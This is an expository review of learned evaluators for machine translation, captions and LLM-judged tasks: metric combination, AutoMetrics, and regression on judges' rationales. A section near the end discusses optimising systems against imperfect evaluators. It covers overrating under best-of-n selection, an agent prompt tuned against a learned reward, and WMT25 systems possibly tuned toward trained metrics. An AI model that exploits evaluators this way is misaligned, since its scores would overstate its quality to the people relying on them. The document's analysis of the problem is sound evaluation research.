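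Winata and colleagues tested transfer within a task by fitting the translation weights on three language pairs and applying them to two others, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. On those two pairs, the evaluator averaged 0.731 and MetricX-24 averaged 0.730. This is a mild test, since existing metrics supplied the scores and only the proportions between three weights had to carry over.

The caption experiment is more demanding because the evaluator was fitted on one dataset and tested on the other. On Flickr8k, fitting to THumB instead of Flickr8k lowered the weighted sum's score only slightly, from 0.664 to 0.638, but lowered the boosted trees' score from 0.670 to 0.595. On THumB, the trees scored higher when fitted to Flickr8k (0.323) than when fitted to THumB itself (0.277), perhaps because Flickr8k has almost three times as many ratings. The paper concludes that the transferred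 evaluators outperform every individual metric, but four of the 12 results it lists, from six variants tested in both directions, are below the best single metric.

So of the two, only NUBIA has been fitted on one task and then used on another. This was possible because its features (similarity, contradiction and perplexity) can be computed for any two English texts. NUBIA's tau of 0.495 on Flickr8k can't be compared directly with MetaMetrics' 0.664. The two papers evidently calculate tau differently, since SPICE has 0.45 in one and about 0.6 in the other.

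### Weights that depend on the source sentence

A fixed weighted sum gives each metric the same weight whether the text is a product title or a page of a novel. In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) let the weights vary with the sentence being translated. The evaluator again uses an embedding, but to determine how the scores are combined rather than as a feature.

The embedding comes from LaBSE, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The k-means algorithm sorts the source sentences of the training data into K clusters with centres c₁, …, c_K, placing each sentence in the cluster whose centre is nearest. In the "hard" version, each cluster has its own combiner. The researchers tried three kinds: ordinary linear regression, a weighted sum found by Bayesian optimisation as in MetaMetrics, and a neural network with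 two hidden layers.

The "soft" version lets a sentence belong partly to several clusters. Its share in cluster k is

r_k = exp(−D_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Dⱼ/T)

where D_k is the squared distance from the sentence's embedding to centre k, and T controls how evenly the shares are spread. The weights for the sentence are then

w = w₀ + r₁v₁ + … + r_K v_K

with a general set of weights w₀ and an adjustment v_k for each cluster. Suppose there are two clusters, at squared distances of 0.4 and 0.8, and T is 0.5. The shares are 0.69 and 0.31. If BLEU has a general weight of 0.2 and adjustments of +0.3 and −0.1, its weight for this sentence is 0.2 + 0.69 × 0.3 − 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.38. All translations of the same sentence get the same weights.

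Zhang and colleagues fitted these models to WMT ratings from 2021 to 2024 for English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian, and tested them on the 2025 ratings. They used six clusters, the number that worked best on validation data from the earlier years. The table gives averages over the four languages for models fitted to all four together. The segment-level score is the share of translation pairs ranked correctly, and the system-level score measures how well comparisons between systems match the raters'.

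| Combiner | Segment, fixed | Segment, six clusters | System, fixed | System, six clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.567 | 0.563 | 0.756 | 0.702 |
| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.373 | 0.335 |
| Soft weights | – | 0.563 | – | 0.670 |

Hard clusters did not improve the results in any row. The neural network with fixed weights was the best combiner. It scored slightly higher than the best single inputs, which were COMET for segments (0.562) and an LLM judge called GEMBA for systems (0.768). Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored lower than the network on segments (0.559) but much higher on systems (0.851).

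The soft weights look successful only when compared with linear regression, and that comparison does not isolate their effect. Ordinary regression is unstable when features are nearly copies of each other, and the pool contained several versions of BLEU and four of MetricX. At the system level, it scored below the roughly 0.5 that random scores would get. The soft version used ridge regression, which reduces this instability by penalising large weights. The paper does not report ridge regression with fixed weights, so the penalty alone might account for part of the improvement. A fixed weighted sum found by Bayesian optimisation, with every weight kept between 0 and 1, beat the soft weights at both levels.

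The extra freedom probably causes the simpler models to overfit. Six clusters leave each combiner with about a sixth of the data, and fitting each language separately raises the number of combiners to 24. With separate combiners for each language, linear regression's system-level result fell from 0.485 without clusters to 0.320 with them. The soft version has seven weights per metric instead of one, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it overfits too. They don't report scores on the training data, so differences between the 2025 ratings and the earlier ones could also be responsible. They also warn that any combiner of this type can learn quirks of its input metrics, such as a reward for literal overlap, as a shortcut to high validation scores.

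The clusters group sentences by length and genre more than by language. BLEU received the largest weight in a cluster of very short texts, mostly from online shops and social media. A version of MetricX-24 received the largest weight for news, and COMET did for long literary passages. The neural network could probably learn much of this from the scores alone, which would explain why clusters made no difference to its results.

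On 11 language pairs not in the fitting data, the network again did best, with 0.558 for segments and 0.794 for systems. Adding clusters changed the segment figure by 0.001 and did not change the system figure. The soft weights reached 0.528 for segments and 0.723 for systems, better than linear regression but below the 0.536 and 0.765 of the fixed weights from Bayesian optimisation.

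## AutoMetrics, a regression over retrieved and generated metrics

The evaluators described so far all combine existing metrics. A company that has just built a travel planner has no metric for travel plans, no reference plans to compare them with, and perhaps fifty ratings from early users. *AutoMetrics*, by Michael Ryan, Yanzhe Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University and American Express (2025), addresses this situation. The method uses a language model to write new metrics for the task, adds existing ones from a collection, and fits a regression that predicts the available ratings from both.

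### Four steps

1. **Generate.** A language model reads candidates with high and low ratings and proposes qualities that might explain the difference. Ten of these become LLM judges that score new candidates from 1 to 5 on one quality each. Five more judges also get a rubric, a description of what each score means. The last two judge overall quality. One has rated examples in its prompt, and the other has instructions that an optimiser rewrote to fit the ratings.
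2. **Retrieve.** The 17 new judges join a collection of 48 published metrics, of which 29 need a reference and 19 do not. Each metric has a written description. A search model and then a language model compare the descriptions with the task and pick the 30 most relevant metrics. Running all of them would be expensive, since one reward model alone needs about 130 GB of graphics memory.
3. **Regress.** A regression on the ratings selects five metrics and weights them.
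4. **Report.** The user gets the chosen metrics, their weights and the correlation with the ratings, plus a warning if that correlation could easily be chance.

In one run on product descriptions, AutoMetrics selected compliance with the required formatting (weight 0.114), the judge with rated examples (0.102), a strong call to action (0.075), good use of customer reviews (0.075) and not mentioning the product's weaknesses (0.065). A developer can read this list and object to an item, which is hard to do with a fine-tuned network.

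Ryan and colleagues compared eight ways of generating metrics on about thirty sets of ratings. With the model Qwen3-32B, judges that saw rated examples had the highest average tau (0.323), followed by judges with optimised instructions (0.287) and single-quality judges (0.281). Short Python programs written by the model averaged only 0.159, but they predicted how wordy people found a chatbot's answers better than single-quality judges did (0.290 against 0.193), probably because a program can count words exactly.

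### Partial least squares

The third step uses partial least squares (PLS). It first standardizes every metric to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let X be the table of standardized scores, with a row for each rated candidate and a column for each metric, and let y hold the ratings minus their mean. PLS looks for the weights w that solve

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², subject to ‖w‖ = 1

Xw is the weighted sum of the metrics for each candidate. The weights need a fixed length because otherwise doubling them all would double the covariance.

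This problem has a simple solution. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so cov(Xw, y) = w·c, where c lists each metric's own covariance with the ratings. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (w·c)² ≤ ‖w‖²‖c‖² = ‖c‖², with equality only if w points along c or directly against it. Therefore

w* = c / ‖c‖

Each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. PLS then computes one combined score per candidate, t = Xw*, and fits an ordinary regression with that single variable:

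ŷ = βt, where β = (t·y) / (t·t)

Adding the mean rating back gives the prediction.

In an invented example, two judges score five texts for clarity and readability. The two sets of scores are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.9.

| Text | Clarity | Readability | Human rating | PLS prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
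| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |

Clarity correlates with the ratings at 0.9 and readability at 0.7. The weight vector must have length 1 and entries in the ratio 9 to 7, so w* = (0.79, 0.61), and β is 0.86. On the original scales, each extra point of clarity adds 0.48 to the prediction and each extra point of readability adds 0.37.

Ordinary least squares gives weights of 1.42 for clarity and −0.58 for readability, so a more readable text would get a lower prediction even though people prefer readable texts. The negative weight comes almost entirely from text B, the only text that scores higher on readability than on clarity. If the raters had given B a 4 and C a 3, the least-squares weights would be 1 and 0, while the PLS weights would move only to 0.53 and 0.47.

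This stability makes the method suitable for many correlated features and few ratings. Least squares estimates the effect of each metric with all the others held constant, but the data provide almost no evidence about that effect when metrics are near-copies of each other. Least squares also has no unique solution when there are more metrics than ratings. PLS estimates each metric's covariance with the ratings separately, so it can handle 30 metrics and 37 ratings.

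AutoMetrics applies PLS twice, first to all 30 metrics and then to the five with the largest absolute weights. By the formula above, the second fit preserves the ratios between the five weights, so it only rescales the predictions and does not change Kendall's tau. The selection therefore in effect keeps the five metrics that correlate most strongly with the training ratings.

Selecting metrics this way would reject a feature that is weak alone but useful in combination, such as the embeddings in Guzmán and colleagues' translation network. It also counts near-identical metrics twice. In one run on travel plans, the five metrics included a rubric for "cultural and local integration" and a judge of "cultural and local experiences". Together they received 43% of the total weight, which may be more than travellers would give to local culture.

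Finally, AutoMetrics drops any generated judge with a negative weight, since its scores were supposed to rise with quality. Existing metrics may keep a negative weight, because a higher value on a measure such as length can indicate a worse text.

### Five tasks, four of them without references

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five sets of ratings.

| Task | Dataset | Rated candidates | Type of rating | References |
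|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | SimpEval | 360 | 1 to 100 | yes |
| Chatbot answers | HelpSteer2 | 20,324 | helpfulness, 1 to 5 | no |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 100 | thumbs up or down | no |
| Code completions | RealHumanEval | 5,204 | accepted or rejected by the programmer | no |
| Travel plans | CoGym | 72 | satisfaction, 1 to 5 | no |

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore can therefore run on only one of the five tasks. On the other four, the pool has 36 metrics (19 existing and 17 generated), so picking 30 removes only six.

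The comparison includes five other methods. The first is the existing metric that did best on the validation ratings. The second is a version of MetaMetrics that fits boosted trees to all the metrics in that paper. The third is ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the ratings. The fourth is a plain LLM judge given the human raters' instructions. The fifth, DnA-Eval, has a language model choose three qualities for each request, score them and set their weights without using any ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau on the test ratings, with 95% intervals over five runs. Its columns are ordered from the largest dataset to the smallest.

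| Evaluator | Chatbot answers | Code completions | Simplified sentences | Product descriptions | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.193 ± 0.00 | 0.074 ± 0.00 |
| MetaMetrics | 0.204 ± 0.00 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.127 ± 0.01 | −0.214 ± 0.01 | −0.119 ± 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.039 ± 0.03 | 0.049 ± 0.06 | 0.076 ± 0.08 | 0.054 ± 0.05 | 0.223 ± 0.20 |
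| *With GPT-4o-mini:* | | | | | |
| Plain judge | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.199 ± 0.13 |
| DnA-Eval | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.234 ± 0.03 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.185 ± 0.10 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.160 ± 0.00 | 0.321 ± 0.04 | 0.334 ± 0.06 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |
| *With Qwen3-32B:* | | | | | |
| Plain judge | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.276 ± 0.19 |
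| DnA-Eval | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.042 ± 0.04 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.353 ± 0.25 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest tau on every task among methods that use the same model or no judge. Some leads are tiny, such as 0.007 over the best existing metric on code. *AutoMetrics* describes the lead as larger than the 95% interval on three tasks (sentences, product descriptions and code), but for the first two this holds only if one ignores the baselines' intervals. With GPT-4o-mini, the method is level with the best existing metric on chatbot answers and fails on travel plans.

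The intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test examples. They show only how much the result varies when the same method runs again on the same test ratings, so a fixed metric gets ± 0.00. Of the 72 travel plans, 37 are in the training set, which leaves at most 35 for testing. With 35 plans, an evaluator that scored at random would have a tau beyond ±0.23 about one time in twenty. The travel-plan test is therefore too small to distinguish AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B (0.365) from DnA-Eval (0.353) or the plain judge (0.276).

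The −0.034 for AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini is likewise compatible with a weak positive correlation, but it is still a warning, because someone who saw only the validation results would have expected the evaluator to work. On the validation plans, the judges that GPT-4o-mini generated had an average tau of 0.45 for single qualities and 0.47 for rubrics.

MetaMetrics has negative values on the two smallest tasks, with 57 training ratings for product descriptions and 37 for travel plans. Boosted trees can easily fit noise in so few examples. But lack of data cannot fully explain the poor results, because MetaMetrics also reached only 0.025 on code, which has thousands of ratings. Many of its inputs were designed to compare a candidate with a reference, and none were designed for code edits or travel plans. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to MetaMetrics because its developers chose a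 separate pool of metrics for each task and offered a weighted sum as an alternative to trees.

The plain judge is a weak baseline on the tasks with yes-or-no ratings. For product descriptions, its only criterion was whether the response was good or bad, and for code, it was whether one would accept the edit. AutoMetrics derived its criteria from rated examples, so part of its lead may come simply from having detailed criteria. The experiment did not include a judge with detailed criteria written by a person.

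### The 33.4% headline

The abstract of *AutoMetrics* reports an improvement in tau of "up to 33.4%" over an LLM judge, and a caption attributes this figure to product descriptions. But the table lists a tau of 0.382 for the method and 0.272 for the judge, a gain of 40%. The 33.4% may be a slip for 0.334, the method's tau on the same task with GPT-4o-mini. The version in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, also gives 33.4%.

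The tau values are more informative than either percentage. On code completions, going from 0.025 to 0.145 is a gain of 480%, but a tau of 0.145 still indicates only weak agreement with programmers.

### Which metrics help, and how many ratings they need

Ryan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones produce the gains. These figures are for Qwen3-32B on the development ratings, so they are not comparable with the test results above.

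| Metrics used | Simplified sentences | Chatbot answers | Product descriptions | Code completions | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing only | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.258 |
| Generated only | 0.276 | 0.308 | 0.503 | 0.132 | 0.433 |
| Both | 0.275 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.152 | 0.329 |
| Both, but only the top one kept | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.353 | 0.145 | 0.356 |

Combining five metrics beats using only the top one on three tasks and does slightly worse on the other two. The largest gain is on product descriptions, where the single metric's results also varied much more, with an interval of ±0.23 over five runs compared with ±0.03 for the combination.

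Existing metrics help with chatbot answers and code but hurt on the two smallest tasks, probably because of chance correlations, as the paper suggests. With 37 ratings, the correlation of an irrelevant metric has a standard deviation of about 1/√36, or 0.17. If 19 such metrics were independent, the largest of their correlations would average about 0.35 in absolute value, enough to put that metric among the five selected. With 640 ratings, the largest would average only about 0.08. Generated judges are safer because they at least measure something related to the task.

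In the 25 test runs with Qwen3-32B, 103 of the 125 selected metrics were generated judges. The other 22 were existing metrics, 20 of them reward models. Overlap metrics therefore contributed almost nothing to these evaluators, partly because four tasks had no references.

Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of training ratings from 5 to 160 for sentences, and up to 640 for chatbot answers and code. On all three, tau rose little beyond about 80 ratings. That is far fewer than the 1,000 examples that Albrecht and Hwa's translation regression needed with nine features, presumably because language models have already learned a good deal about what makes an answer helpful. But tau levels off at a moderate value at best, and at a low one on code. With fewer than 80 ratings, AutoMetrics now uses only generated judges by default.

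Judges generated with one language model did worse when another model ran them, so the paper recommends repeating the whole procedure when a better model comes out. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B are well behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model would probably improve both the plain judge and AutoMetrics, but these results do not show which would improve more.

### Sensitivity and stability

Two further tests change the candidates instead of comparing scores with ratings. For the first, a language model devises ways to make candidates worse in the quality that people rated, and applies them. For the second, it rewords or reorders the text, or swaps in synonyms, while trying to keep the quality the same. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1,

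sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[s_worse < s_orig]

stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |s_orig − s_same|

Here N is the number of candidates, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is the share of damaged texts that score lower than the original. Stability is lower when harmless changes move the score more. If two rewordings change the scores from 0.70 to 0.62 and from 0.50 to 0.54, the stability is 1 − (0.08 + 0.04)/2 = 0.94.

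Neither stability nor sensitivity is very informative alone. An evaluator that gives every text 0.5 has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. A working evaluator also has high stability if its scores lie close together, because no change can move them far.

AutoMetrics had a sensitivity between 81.0% and 97.8% on sentences, chatbot answers and travel plans, compared with 50% for random scores. Its stability was also higher than that of random scores on all three. To check the altered texts, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 simplified sentences: 30 originals, 30 with harmless changes and 90 with damage. These ratings had a sensitivity of 83% and a stability of 0.80, so most of the changes had the intended effect, but about one in six damaged sentences did not get a lower rating.

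High sensitivity is compatible with the modest tau values because the sensitivity test is easier. It only requires an evaluator to score a deliberately damaged text below the original, while tau covers pairs of different texts whose quality may be close. The test is also circular, like ReXamine-Global's test of radiology metrics, because it relies on a language model both to damage the texts and to detect the damage.

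### Optimising an agent against the evaluator

Developers also use evaluators as targets, changing a system until its score rises. Part of that rise can be overrating. Suppose the evaluator's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a system writes eight drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that draft scores on average about 2.0 above the mean, of which 1.0 is better quality and 1.0 is overrating. Choosing by score still helps, but the improvement looks twice as large as it is. Training against the evaluator can be worse, because the system can learn to produce whatever the evaluator overrates, while choosing among drafts only exploits errors that happen to occur.

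Ryan and colleagues tried AutoMetrics as an optimization target on Tau-Bench, where an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. A program can check whether the agent completed each task correctly, which provides a true reward to compare with the learned one. They used 25 of the 50 tasks for training and the rest for testing, and ran the agent eight times on each training task. AutoMetrics then learned to predict the true reward from these 200 runs, using only generated judges. It selected five judges and dropped two because their weights were negative. The remaining three assessed whether the agent applied membership benefits correctly, passed difficult cases to a human, and followed the airline's rules. Their combined score had a tau of just 0.25 with the true reward.

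Next, they used GEPA, an optimiser that revises an agent's prompt based on earlier runs, once with the true reward as its target and once with AutoMetrics. After 2,000 runs, they measured the agent's success on the 25 test tasks, averaged over five trials.

| Target of the optimisation | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| True reward | 0.680 ± 0.11 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.720 ± 0.06 |

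These averages correspond to 15, 17 and 18 tasks out of 25. The improvement over the original agent is statistically significant across trials, so an evaluator with a low tau was still a useful optimisation target. The one-task difference between the two optimised agents is far too small to support the paper's claim that AutoMetrics can match "or exceed" a true reward. AutoMetrics may have done well because the judges also write down their reasoning, which an optimiser can use to identify what went wrong, while the true reward only records whether the agent succeeded.

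The 200 runs provide much less information than 200 independent ratings would. They come from only 25 tasks, and the settings kept randomness low, so the eight attempts at each task were probably much alike. If the tasks about baggage were easy, for example, a judge that gave high scores to any conversation about baggage would correlate with success without measuring how well the agent worked. *AutoMetrics* warns that enlarging a dataset with synthetic data from limited sources can produce metrics that track such artefacts, and advises having domain experts remove suspicious metrics.

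The automatic filter can catch only part of this problem, because a judge unrelated to success is as likely to get a positive weight by chance as a negative one. Two of the five judges had negative weights, so some of the positive weight on the other three may also be due to chance, although their subjects are plausible for an airline agent.

### Translation systems and the WMT25 ranking

The 2025 translation competition is a larger case of possible optimisation against evaluators. Its organisers could not afford human ratings for every system, so they first ranked all systems by an equal-weight average of five scores, three from trained metrics and two from LLM judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* cautions about systems that re-rank their own outputs by a metric, and also notes that some teams had used one of the judging methods directly as a reward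 model.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human ratings. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had ranked first in the automatic evaluation for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the top systems and rated Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still strong for its size, and the best of the systems limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters.

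The separate scores for English to Egyptian Arabic already contained a hint of this. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL (trained) | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX-24 (trained) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| XCOMET-XL (trained) | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| Judge using Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Judge using GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both LLM judges preferred Gemini. Because the trained metrics outnumbered the judges, the average favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, which received an automatic rank of 1.0 against Gemini's 5.6. Optimisation against trained metrics would produce this pattern, but the metrics might also overrate a system's style without any such tuning, so the scores alone cannot establish the cause.

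The organisers averaged several kinds of evaluator partly to defend against such tuning. They acknowledge that trained metrics tend to agree with one another and that teams may have optimised against LLM judges too. Averaging protects against exploitation only to the degree that the evaluators make different mistakes. The three airline judges were less protected than the WMT ranking because one language model generated and ran all three, so wording that misleads it on one criterion could also mislead it on the other two.

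## Quantitative LLM judges, regression on a judge's written reasons and score

The judges in AutoMetrics write reasons along with their scores, but its regression uses only the scores. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) uses both. An LLM judge first writes a rationale, a short assessment of the candidate, and then gives a score. A linear model predicts the human rating from the score and an embedding of the rationale. Guzmán and colleagues' translation network also combined metric scores with text vectors, but the vectors represented the translations themselves rather than comments about them.

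### The least-squares judge

The simplest of the four versions predicts a rating as

f(e, b) = [φ(e); b] · θ + c

where e is the rationale, φ(e) its embedding and b the judge's score. Training determines the constant c and θ, which holds one weight per feature. The embedding comes from the last layer of the judge itself and has 4,096 coordinates. The judge stays frozen, so training never changes the language model.

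Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, 0.2 and −0.5, and the judge gave a score of 4. With weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of 2.5, the prediction is 0.2 − 0.4 + 2.0 + 2.5 = 4.3.

Training minimizes

L(θ) = Σ (f(eₜ, bₜ) − sₜ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where sₜ is the human rating of example t. The second term is a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of every weight. Sahoo and colleagues choose λ by five-fold cross-validation.

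Including b lets the model reproduce the original judge's score, by giving every coordinate a weight of 0, giving b a weight of 1 and setting c to 0. The best possible weights therefore cannot have a higher expected error than the judge. The paper also proves that, with enough ratings, the fitted weights come close to the best ones with high probability.

This guarantee covers only the average error on texts and ratings from the same source as the training data. The fitted weights do not revert to the original judge on other kinds of text. The proof also assumes no penalty. The penalty pulls the weight of b towards 0 along with the other weights, so a very strong one would lead to a constant prediction instead of the judge's score. Penalising the distance of that weight from 1 would preserve the fallback. Finally, the number of ratings needed depends on the complexity of the model, and a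 few hundred are not many for thousands of weights.

### A hundred ratings and 4,096 coordinates

The model has 4,098 parameters and only 100 ratings to fit, so it could match every rating exactly, even if the ratings were random. Chance correlations are a bigger problem here than in AutoMetrics, which had at most 19 existing metrics to choose from on its smallest tasks. If all 4,096 coordinates were irrelevant, about 200 of them would still correlate with the 100 ratings beyond ±0.2.

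The embeddings of 100 rationales vary along at most 99 perpendicular directions, which one can choose so that positions along different directions are uncorrelated. The ridge weight for each direction is then

Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

where x is a rationale's position along the direction and y is its rating, both measured from their means.

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Along one direction, the rationales' positions also have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with the ratings at 0.3, so Σxy = 30 and Σx² = 100. Along another direction, their positions have a standard deviation of only 0.01 and correlate with the ratings at 0.1 by chance, so Σxy = 0.1 and Σx² = 0.01.

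| Direction | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide variation, real correlation | 0.30 | 0.297 |
| Tiny variation, chance correlation | 10 | 0.099 |

A new rationale about an unfamiliar type of text might lie 0.1 further along the second direction. This would change the prediction by a whole point without the penalty and by 0.01 with it.

The fit's effective number of parameters is the sum of Σx² / (Σx² + λ) over all directions. With five directions where Σx² is much larger than λ and 94 where it is much smaller, the sum is about 6, compared with 99 without the penalty. AutoMetrics also limits the fit's flexibility, using partial least squares to fit a single combined score.

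### One judge for categories, two for pairs

The multinomial judge treats ratings as separate categories. The probability of rating s is proportional to

exp([φ(e); log p_s] · θ_s + c_s)

where p_s is the probability that the original judge assigns to s. Each rating has its own weights, so a seven-point scale requires about 28,700.

The other two judges predict which of two candidates people prefer. They are named after the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model of choice. For the BTL judge, the language model compares both candidates in one rationale and prefers the first with probability p. The prediction is

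σ([φ(e); log(p/(1 − p))] · θ + c)

where σ again turns a sum into a probability. BTL2 starts from two separate assessments. It uses the difference between the two rationales' embeddings and sets p = b₁/(b₁ + b₂), so scores of 4 and 2 give the first candidate a starting probability of 0.67.

### Two datasets with human ratings and two without

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Training examples used | Test examples |
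|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback | people, rating summaries from 1 to 7 | 859 | 6,310 |
| HelpSteer2 | people, rating chatbot answers on five points | 2,030 | 1,040 |
| Offset Bias | synthetic pairs of a good answer and a fluent but flawed one | 680 | 1,700 |
| Nectar | GPT-4, ranking seven answers to each prompt | 8,390 | 21,000 |

Only the first two datasets therefore test agreement with human ratings. A high score on Nectar means that the judge agrees with GPT-4, and a high score on Offset Bias means that it detects flaws the dataset's designers planted.

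Sahoo and colleagues used two small base judges, Prometheus (7 billion parameters, trained for evaluation) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion, general-purpose). They normally trained on a randomly chosen tenth of the available examples and averaged the results over ten such selections. The baselines were the same judges fine-tuned on the ratings, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and JudgeLM, another specialised judge. The table gives the mean squared error, Pearson's r and Kendall's tau for the two sets of human ratings, with Prometheus as the base judge.

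| Predictor | Summaries: error | r | tau | Chatbot answers: error | r | tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 6.35 | 0.317 | 0.272 | 2.23 | 0.197 | 0.134 |
| Least-squares judge | 2.63 | 0.323 | 0.214 | 1.43 | 0.295 | 0.187 |
| Multinomial judge | 3.24 | 0.318 | 0.212 | 1.66 | 0.171 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Prometheus | 3.62 | 0.370 | 0.285 | 2.13 | 0.336 | 0.271 |
| Llama 70B | 5.14 | 0.448 | 0.380 | 1.80 | 0.274 | 0.244 |
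| JudgeLM | 3.82 | 0.153 | 0.129 | 1.64 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| *Mean human rating for every text* | 2.87 | – | – | 1.56 | – | – |
| *Prometheus's score, rescaled* | 2.58 | 0.317 | 0.272 | 1.50 | 0.197 | 0.134 |

The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from its confusion matrices, which count how often each judge score occurred with each human rating. The least-squares judge cuts the error on summaries by more than half, but giving every summary the average human rating would cut it nearly as much. Prometheus scored summaries about 1.6 points too low on average and never gave a 5 or a 6. Correcting its score b with the formula 3.89 + 0.32b gives an error of 2.58, slightly below that of the least-squares judge, which also uses the 4,096 coordinates of the rationale's embedding. The embedding therefore added no measurable accuracy on summaries. The formula was fitted to the test ratings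 themselves, but with only two fitted numbers and over 6,000 ratings, the advantage is negligible.

The regression did help on chatbot answers. Its error fell below what rescaling alone can achieve, and r rose from 0.197 to 0.295, but the model still explains only about 8% of the variance in the ratings.

The multinomial judge's accuracy has a similar explanation. It predicted the exact rating for 22.9% of summaries, compared with 16.8% for Prometheus, but always predicting 7 would have been right for 24.7%. On chatbot answers, its accuracy was 41.6%, the same as if it had always predicted the top rating.

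The larger Llama was clearly the best option for ranking summaries, despite its high error. The drop in tau from Prometheus to the least-squares judge is less serious than it looks, because Prometheus gives many texts the same score and the paper evidently uses a version of tau that corrects for ties, which favours coarse scores. But with Llama 8B as the base judge, r on summaries fell from 0.277 to 0.225, so the fallback prevented a rise in squared error but not a loss of correlation.

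### Preferences, fine-tuning and the number of ratings

The next table shows how often each judge chose the answer labelled as better.

| Judge | Offset Bias, Prometheus | Offset Bias, Llama 8B | Nectar, Prometheus | Nectar, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base judge, separate scores | 64.8% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Base judge, direct comparison | 53.5% | 53.1% | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| BTL | 60.5% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 69.4% |
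| BTL2 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 71.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 78.8% | 72.3% | 75.1% | 77.0% |

BTL2's results on Offset Bias are the strongest evidence that rationales contain information the scores lack. With 680 training pairs, it matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama (80.2%). But the same procedure planted the flaws in both the training and test pairs, so the regression may have learned how a judge comments on flaws planted this way. On Nectar, BTL did slightly worse than the comparison judge it was built on, despite 8,390 training pairs. The theoretical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers the logistic loss, and a model can improve that loss while choosing the right answer less often.

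On the human ratings, fine-tuning led to larger squared errors than the least-squares judge with both base judges. Its correlations were higher only when Prometheus was the base judge. With Llama 8B, r was the same on summaries (0.225) and lower on chatbot answers (0.225 against 0.290). The larger errors are unsurprising, because ordinary fine-tuning rewards the exact score and treats small and large errors alike, while the least-squares judge minimizes the squared error directly. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik) removes this difference by fine-tuning a judge with a loss that accounts for the numerical distance between scores. The journal version of the 2025 paper, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026), uses TRACT as its fine-tuning baseline and describes the regression judges as "competitive" with it. The 2025 paper had said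 that the regression judges could outperform fine-tuning in both quality and speed.

On summaries, fitting the least-squares judge took 0.8 minutes on one graphics processor, including the time to compute the embeddings, compared with 14 minutes for fine-tuning.

Sahoo and colleagues also varied the number of ratings used for training. With 1% of the training data (86 summaries or 203 chatbot answers), the least-squares judge had a lower error than any base judge. On summaries, always predicting the average of the 86 human ratings would also have a lower error than any base judge, so this result is little evidence about the embedding's value. The least-squares judge had a lower error than fine-tuning at every size except the full set of 8,590 summaries. On Offset Bias, BTL2 did better than fine-tuning with up to 680 pairs but worse with more. Fine-tuning did better on Nectar.

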